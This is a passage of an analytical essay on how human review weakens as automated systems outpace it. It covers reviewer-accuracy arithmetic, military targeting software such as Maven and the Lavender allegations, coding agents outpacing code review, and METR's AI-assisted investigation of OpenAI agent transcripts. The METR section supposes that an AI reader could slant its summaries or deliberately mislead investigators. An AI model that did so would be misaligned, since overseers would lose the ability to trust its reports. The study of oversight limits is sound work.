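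The way people use a tool also matters. Chin and colleagues describe research on management consultants, some of whom gave AI selected tasks, kept the judgement for themselves, and improved their skills in their own field. Others handed over both the analysis and the evaluation, worked quickly, and learned nothing new about either the field or AI. The consultants apparently chose their own approach, so those who delegated less may also have been keener to learn. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The office could do the same by having each reader handle ten reports a day without seeing the recommendation, which would take half an hour at three minutes each.

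### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers don't always accept a machine's output. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators ran the process by hand at night unless a manager was present. People who are proud of a skill may not want to leave the work to a machine, even one that does it better.

In the fake news experiment, the chatbot argued for the correct answer, but people who had started with the wrong one did not change their minds in about 19 per cent of conversations. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 7.3 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers. In the second, they rejected 19.7 per cent without a time limit and 32.6 per cent with one, though some may have run out of time before answering.

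The opioid case is an example from real work. By the expert's standard, the language model found far more of the relevant documents on its own than when the junior lawyers had the final say.

Checking a computer's work can make results worse even when the reviewer makes no unusual mistakes. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. A reader who works out her own answer to every report before comparing it with the recommendation might be less likely to err on each one, but she will get through fewer reports.

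### When a check adds accuracy

A reviewer improves accuracy if she corrects more wrong recommendations than she spoils right ones. If software makes 1,200 recommendations and is right 98 per cent of the time, 24 are wrong and 1,176 are right. A reviewer who corrects 80 per cent of the errors fixes about 19. If she also replaces 2 per cent of the right recommendations with worse ones, she spoils about 24, and the office ends up with more errors than it would have had without her. As the software improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so the reviewer has to become more selective about what she rejects.

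People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 20.2 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones. Assume, generously, that they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one. At those rates, their review would raise the score of a chatbot that is right 50 times in 100 to about 56, but lower the score of one that is right 95 times to about 89. Review would reduce accuracy for any chatbot that is right more than about 73 times in 100. People would probably reject fewer answers from a chatbot they knew to be reliable, so these figures illustrate the risk of careless review and are not a forecast.

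Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a human asked to judge the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". When the two disagree, the company has no clear way to choose whose decision to accept.

Suppose software and a human reviewer each read reports and decide whether to stop a machine or leave it running. The software is right 98 per cent of the time, the reviewer working alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 reports, they will disagree about 116, and the software will be right in 98 of those cases. If the reviewer always accepts the software's answer, 980 decisions will be right, the same number as without her. If she always overrules it when they disagree, 900 will be right. Deferring to the software is sensible if she knows nothing else, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring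 to a better system can be the best choice. An outsider who sees her approve a wrong recommendation can't easily tell whether she was deferring sensibly or showing automation bias.

She can help if she can tell which of the 116 disagreements are the 18 in which she is right, and she can do this when she has information that the software lacks. For example, an engineer may have phoned that morning to say that he had replaced a faulty sensor, and nobody has entered it in the records. The software recommends stopping the press because the recorded temperature is alarming, but she knows that the old sensor was giving false readings. If she has such information in 10 of the 18 cases and accepts the software's recommendation in all the other disagreements, the office gets 990 decisions right, and her review has halved the number of errors.

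The office should enter calls like the engineer's in its records where it can, so that the software has the same information and the reader has less to add. But people learn many things from conversations that nobody writes down, and they may not know that a fact matters until a recommendation conflicts with it.

Such a reader needs time to recognise the conflict. Eighteen seconds may be enough if the recommendation names the press and she remembers the call, but it is too short to phone an engineer about a recommendation that merely looks odd. She also needs to form her own view before the software influences her. Radiologists in the MASAI breast-screening trial were supposed to do this by examining each image before looking at the software's marks. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so its results don't show how much the radiologists added.

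The office can find out whether its readers' refusals help by recording what happened after each one. If all mistakes are equally harmful and there are only two options, refusals improve accuracy when more than half of them are right. If failing to stop a dangerous machine does 100 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, overruling the software to stop a machine is worthwhile even when the reader is right only one time in fifty. These records won't include the wrong recommendations that readers approved, so the office also has to check a random sample of approvals, as it does with the reports the filter rejects.

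## How has automation of military intelligence changed human control?

The United States military has automated more of its review of information than most offices have, starting with drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Analysts usually typed what they did notice into a spreadsheet. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, whom the Pentagon put in charge of fixing this, said that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks connected with staring at video, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

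Shanahan thought it unrealistic to hire another 1,000 analysts, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Some material would require many more. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, so keeping up would take more than 20,000 analysts.

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven to process the video with software. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The software would detect and classify objects, beginning with 38 classes, and alert analysts, according to a Department of Defense account from that year. Work took the volume of video as given, the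 assumption Suchman criticises.

### From the camera to the strike

The Maven Smart System is a software platform that grew out of Project Maven and was built mainly by the data company Palantir. If a drone films a missile unit's lorry, the process from filming to strike has six stages: collection, detection, fusion (combining sources), nomination (proposing a target), approval and action.

The film arrives with satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the system in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

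Analysts used to search video for objects such as lorries themselves. Now a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around each object it finds, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The analyst can still see the original images, but has little reason to look at those without a box. By checking labels, the analyst will catch a tractor that the model labelled a missile launcher, but not a launcher under a tarpaulin that the model didn't mark.

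Staff used to fuse data by collecting results from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that gathering the data took 97 per cent of people's time and left 3 per cent for analysing it. The software now puts everything on one map. Staff can open the original video or radar more easily, from the same screen, but they no longer have to look at it to get an answer.

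They may also lose sight of where the information came from. Suppose the map shows that two sources, each wrong one time in ten, have identified the lorry. Both will be wrong only one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if they rely on the same intercepted phone call. An analyst who had collected the printouts herself might have noticed that both reports came from the same call.

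Language models can add narration at this point. A Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the system can sift through vast libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

The software then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit the lorry, taking account of distance, fuel and time. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person picks the target and the weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on a video feed. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of a Reuters story. On this description, a person is involved in every strike, but a machine can now select, label or summarise everything that person reads before giving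 the order.

### How widely the military uses Maven

Every US combatant command was using Maven by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, put the number of users at about 20,000, four times as many as a year earlier. CSIS dates that figure to May 2025 and estimates that the number has since reached roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months.

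In the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of the system peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Reading that much ordinary prose would take 175,000 people six hours. The amount of new prose was probably much smaller, because token counts usually include code and text that the models process repeatedly.

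Stanley says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with the targets already marked. CSIS also quotes an assessment that, in army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the American invasion of Iraq. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. That claim is harder to assess because outsiders can't ask the official how the agency measured it.

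Most of these figures come from officials who run the system or from the company that sells it. They measure how much work people do with Maven and how fast, but not how many of the targets were correct.

The language model may also change. Anthropic's Claude has powered these features, including during the war with Iran, but the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. The Pentagon also required its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged that requirement in court. A replacement may omit different details when summarizing the same reports, so officers who have learned what one model tends to miss will have to learn what the new one misses.

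### Intelligence that no analyst has touched

Some finished intelligence now reaches senior officials without an analyst's involvement. In 2025 Whitworth announced that the NGA was putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", on such products. GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, comes from images and maps. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he says the label matters because it lets commanders, the defence secretary and the president weigh the risk and perhaps ask more questions.

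The director's public statement leaves little doubt that the products exist, but "no human hands" may describe quite different things. Whitworth said the label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine interpreted the image or distributed the product. A machine that distributes an analyst's finished assessment does much less than one that interprets the image. The agency would not release the template, and Whitworth's description does not show how many products fall into each group.

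A label also helps only if somebody can answer the reader's questions. A president who asks whether the vehicles in a picture are tanks would normally get an answer from the analyst who identified them. If a machine identified them, the president has to wait while an analyst examines the picture for the first time. Whitworth acknowledged that a person may need to double-check the model's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

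### The allegations about Lavender

American officials describe what people are supposed to approve, but say little about how carefully those people review it. The most detailed public allegations about the quality of human review come from anonymous Israeli officers.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him about a system called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male. The officers also said the army had checked several hundred of the system's selections and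 knew that about 10 per cent were wrong.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were errors. Checking a target's sex would reveal that a militant's wife was now using his phone, but not that Lavender had flagged another man with the militant's name. At 20 seconds per target, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The Israeli military rejected the allegations in a statement to the *Guardian*, which published the officers' accounts on the same day. The military said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

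Both accounts include a database about suspected militants and people who approve targets. The 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent depend on testimony that outsiders cannot check. The officers are more believable because they had little to gain by describing their own part in the bombing, but the testimony of six people cannot establish how a whole army worked. The two accounts of review conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what analysts were required to do, while the officers described what they did under pressure to produce more targets.

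### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets policy on human control of weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, according to a Department of Defense summary. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023).

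The US government told United Nations talks in 2018 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. The word does not mean a fixed number of minutes or a minimum amount of information. The government added that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander could therefore comply by choosing the area and hours in which a gun may shoot down incoming rockets, without approving each shot. Britain similarly requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

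It is less clear whether the directive applies to software that only recommends targets. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Maven does not meet that definition as long as a person selects the target. The directive's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that suggest potential targets to an operator, which is close to what Maven does. However, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read these categories as applying to the drone or missile rather than to the software that directs it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

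CSIS wants the definition of autonomous weapons to include any software that can select and engage targets by itself. Read strictly, that would still exclude a system that requires a person's approval, even if the person always approves. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply to that person, but they don't specify how long an officer must review a target before approving it.

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A Senate committee also approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive, but putting the phrase into law would not make it more precise.

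### Why commanders want the speed

A mobile missile launcher can leave within minutes, so a staff that needs an hour to find it will often be too late. Software can also keep looking when people are busy with something else. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, recounts an example from Manson's book. During the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed.

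The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat later said the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle as designed, but that was not enough to establish who was inside.

Automation might also help soldiers distinguish civilians from combatants. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that its models now match or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Software could also compare thousands of planned targets with recent images. On the first day of the Iran war, American strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. A program could have flagged every target that nobody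 had checked for six months. Stanley says he wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes, with people contributing context and an understanding of the law.

There is little public evidence so far that automating military intelligence has reduced civilian harm. The US military began using Project Maven, its AI system for analyzing drone footage, in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi examined this early use and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. According to the headline of his article, harm increased. But the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that year, so the software may not have caused the increase.

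### Whether approval becomes a formality

Commanders can use the time that software saves to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets. The army's exercises suggest how much of it might go to striking more. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, the human time spent on each target falls by 99 per cent. That would do no harm if the other 1,980 had only been fetching data. But if Cukor's estimate applied to the older cell, its members spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, which adds up to the full-time work of 60 people. Even if software now did all the fetching, the new cell of 20 would have only a third as much time to analyse each target. Fetching data faster therefore doesn't guarantee more time for analysis, although the real fraction may be quite different, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell.

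Reviewers would be under much more pressure if Maven ran at full capacity. Whitworth reportedly said that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, a figure that Tom's Hardware took from another outlet. Twenty people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds to review each one, though no one is known to have approved recommendations at that rate. Review times are even harder to infer from the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, because many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

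In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Automation bias is one reason for concern. Another is that wrongly delaying an attack and wrongly approving one have different consequences for the officer responsible. If she holds back a target for ten minutes and a missile launcher fires, her commander will know almost immediately, but if she approves an attack on farm labourers, an investigation may take months and the military may never accept that they were civilians. Officers who learn from experience will therefore probably approve attacks faster.

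Time pressure can come from an army's own commanders as well as from the enemy. A mobile launcher may drive away, but a warehouse will still be there in an hour. When officers have only a minute or two to approve a strike on a building, it is usually because their commanders want to hit so many targets that day.

### Records that could settle the question

Because Maven takes a target from detection to strike order on one platform, the military could record the whole process. For each recommendation, it would need to record when an officer opened it, whether she looked at the original video, what she decided and when. The same records from Lavender would show whether 20-second reviews were one officer's habit or normal practice.

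If officers reject 1 per cent of recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officers may be careless. To find out which, a separate team would have to review the raw material for a random sample of approved targets, without knowing the earlier decision. If it found that 5 per cent of the approvals were wrong and that the mistakes were visible in video nobody had opened, approval would have been largely a formality for those targets. The military's case would be much stronger if errors were rare and officers had regularly stopped bad strikes after looking at the video. Investigators would also need to record whom each strike killed and compare the results with similar strikes from before Maven.

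The Pentagon may never have monitoring records for some of its AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers still have time to arrange monitoring. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

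Other records exist but are not public. The number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon reviewed the attack on Barakat's vehicle a second time but never released the results.

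## What happens when AI systems produce work faster than people can review it?

Software companies keep review records of a kind that the public doesn't have for military targeting. Most programmers submit a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which contains the edits and a short description. A colleague normally reads it, and may comment, before someone *merges* it, or accepts it into the program. If the change causes trouble, a programmer can *revert* it, restoring the old code. The logs record who approved each pull request and when, so researchers can count the changes that no person reviewed.

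Programmers also use AI agents far more than people in other fields. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the interface other companies use to build on Claude, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### From approving to watching

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a website charges some customers twice. The agent takes 60 actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests.

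At first the agent asks her permission before each of its 60 actions. Most of the requests are harmless, and she gets used to saying yes. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an approval rate of 93 per cent for requests of this kind. At ten seconds each, the requests take ten minutes in total, in pieces too short for her to use for anything else.

She then lets the agent work on a separate copy of the program and reads only the finished pull request, so she now approves the 60 actions as a batch. She still decides whether to merge the changes, and she can read every changed line, but she may not learn which other explanations the agent considered and dropped.

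Once a developer has five agents running, she might let them merge small changes without asking her. She watches their progress and interrupts when something looks wrong, which is called being "on the loop". She can stop a bad change only if she happens to be looking at the right agent.

With 50 agents, she can't watch them all, so another AI system reads their logs and writes her a report every evening. She can revert any change the report mentions. But if an agent makes the double charging worse at nine in the morning, customers will pay twice all day before she hears about it. She has the authority to reject any change throughout, but she is out of the loop for that day's charges.

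Discovering a mistake late matters less when it is easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million. Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

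### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed an unnamed customer-support software company as its programmers adopted AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

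By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of these pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if people had met the target by splitting up their work.

More people were also contributing code, so the company's total output of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company's review practices also changed.

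| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI software reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At each period's review rate, people reviewed 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310. The number of pull requests they reviewed more than doubled, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

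The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Approving without comment isn't always careless, because a good change may not need any. But if reviewers had kept to their earlier standard, they would probably have had more to say about twice as many changes. They did take some care over AI-written work. They wrote about 9 per cent more comments on it than on other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first review to the merge.

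Careful review never returned to its earlier speed. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from the first edit to the merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sped up its work overall by letting more changes bypass careful review, and late in the study it began to let AI software review and approve some of them automatically. The managers' target may have encouraged this because it counted merged pull requests. Long waits for review would have kept managers from reaching it, but skipping review would not.

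He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. Developers who had merged AI-written code were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same margin, so they seem simply to have been busier.

The steady share of reverts is better news than a sceptic might have expected, but the total number of changes tripled, so the number of reverts nearly tripled too. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it. People notice a crash even if nobody has read the code, but a small security hole may go unnoticed for years. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, so fewer people will understand a part of the program that only software has read.

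The study followed a single company that welcomed AI, paid for as much of it as staff wanted and had many new projects, where the tools helped most. It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with experience. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests.

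The company's logs also don't record how many faults the AI reviewers missed, but there is some evidence from academic peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that after the AAAI conference added an AI review to each paper's human reviews, 49.4 per cent of survey respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14 per cent disagreed. These figures reflect the impressions of people who could compare the AI review with human ones. That comparison wasn't possible for about a third of the software company's pull requests, which had no human review.

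In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) predicts that AI will eventually write and review academic papers. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of clear, thorough work, but he argues that they should now mostly ignore the prose because anyone can generate it. Code reviewers face a similar problem if they use tidy code as a quick sign that the programmer was careful.

### Much more code, slightly more software

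If review is holding work back, writing code faster should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

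Developers who had adopted every generation of coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that other people can use.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and some human work. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. To see what 0.25 means, take a single stage in which code and human work count equally:

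output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it above 1.26. Software passes through several such stages, and the gain shrinks at each one.

The estimate of 0.25 does not by itself prove that people are the bottleneck, because the researchers chose it to fit the shrinking gains they wanted to explain. Besides review, the human work in their model includes deciding what to build and when it is ready to publish, and adding reviewers would not speed up either decision.

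Other explanations don't require a bottleneck. AI tools may write wordier code, which would make lines of code a poor measure of work. A release may contain ten new features instead of three, which a count of releases would miss. Some developers may be starting experiments they never meant to publish. The extra software may also be poor or unwanted. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased in any of them. They can't tell whether the additional apps are bad or whether users need longer to find them. Their developer data also come mostly from public projects, so they are weak evidence about the software that companies write for themselves.

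The two studies are fairly compatible, because when people can't review everything, finished work either waits for review or gets used without it. Some of the GitHub developers' extra code may still be waiting, while the company merged most of its extra code by reviewing less. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning extra reviewers to some teams. If those teams published more software than the others, a shortage of review was at least part of the problem.

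### What experienced users do

People who work with agents may approve more work automatically because they have stopped caring or because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, offers some evidence about which explanation is right. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

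More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, a turn being the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, while experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step, which leaves beginners little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. In the weapons debate, these two kinds of supervision are called being "in the loop" and "on the loop".

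This reading is reasonable, because people who ignored the agent completely would not interrupt it more often. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that many people were following the work. In another 17 per cent, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which takes less attention to notice.

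The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent is weaker evidence that people supervise as well as they did before. A beginner can stop a bad action by refusing permission, so some of the increase may just be people objecting in a different way. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt in each turn. Both rates are averages for everyone with a given amount of experience, so some users may approve everything and look away while others watch closely and interrupt often.

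Nor does the interruption rate show how many errors people missed. Only a random check of the turns they left alone could do that.

The experienced group is also unusual. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People whose agents made serious mistakes may have stopped using them long before reaching that number.

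People seem to supervise complicated work less closely than simple work. On tasks done through Anthropic's interface for developers, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half-hour that people could concentrate on a quiet display in the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited.

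The agent can also stop to ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. These questions help a person who isn't watching, as long as they come at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that they may not.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents, but most public information about this comes from the companies themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

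OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or nearly 25 hours of agents' work for each eight-hour day. A researcher who spent the whole day reviewing this work would have less than 20 minutes for each hour of it. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

From January to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers were still steering the longer tasks, and OpenAI says that agents need considerable steering to succeed. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. The finding does not show how many interventions corrected a mistake, or what happened on tasks that looked successful but weren't.

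A fall in interventions is hard to interpret. Anthropic says that between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with good supervision, because better agents need less help. But staff who had started to trust the agent too much would also intervene less, and would probably count more of its work as successful.

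OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. Agents' output included very little high-level planning. But agents increasingly monitor the experiments that inform these decisions, and they have replaced some conversations between colleagues. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers may well get help faster this way, but a team that hears about fewer failures is less likely to notice when several people have the same problem.

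Outside estimates of AI-written code measure different things. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) written by AI. They applied it to the work of 170,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. The customer-support company's 90 per cent comes from a later date and counts whole pull requests that the company itself labelled, so the two figures don't show a threefold rise. The share of AI-written code that a person had read before it took effect would be more useful for judging human control, and the laboratories could publish that from their own logs.

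### Reading the agents' records

When something goes wrong with a large group of AI agents, investigators have to read the records the agents leave. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did this after a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The records covered about 1,200 agents and included more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went through them in six days at OpenAI's offices.

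They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. At an average reading speed, a transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, would take 105 hours to read. Three people reading for six hours a day would have finished about one transcript in the six days. If every transcript were that length, one person would need roughly 91 years to read them all.

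So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often directed other agents, looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found these pages hard to follow too, and the most important findings often did not stand out.

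To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This was a good test of whether they had the right files, but it couldn't show whether the AI readers had found the important passages in them.

Checking the analysis was harder, because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without the pages around it. One AI reader left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found.

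Some of the errors may be biased in the same direction. The model often described events from the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries could be too charitable. A second AI reader, asked to recheck one such summary, suggested that the first reader had been too harsh, but the investigators thought it had been too lenient. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this.

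METR says that it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but that it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The number of agents is fairly reliable because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts with a simple text search, which anyone with access to its files could repeat. The accounts of what particular agents were trying to do are less reliable, because in several cases an AI system chose and summarised the episode, and no person read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

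## Who gains power when people rely on automated filters and summaries?

METR's investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read the records of OpenAI's own agents. A company that supplies the model used to investigate it has a chance to influence what the investigators find.

The office with 10,000 reports a day has the same weakness. The company that sells the filter could change how the filter scores reports, or the instructions the language model receives for writing the briefing. A supplier hiding a faulty part could word its reports so that the briefing repeats them. Somebody who wanted the office to miss a warning could bury it under thousands of worthless reports. Researchers have studied versions of all three tactics on the public internet.

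### What the owner of a feed can do

A platform's owner can change the ranking for every user at once by editing a few numbers in a formula. Each user sees only one feed and can't compare it with another, so outsiders who want to see the effect of a change have to collect what the same people would see under different settings.

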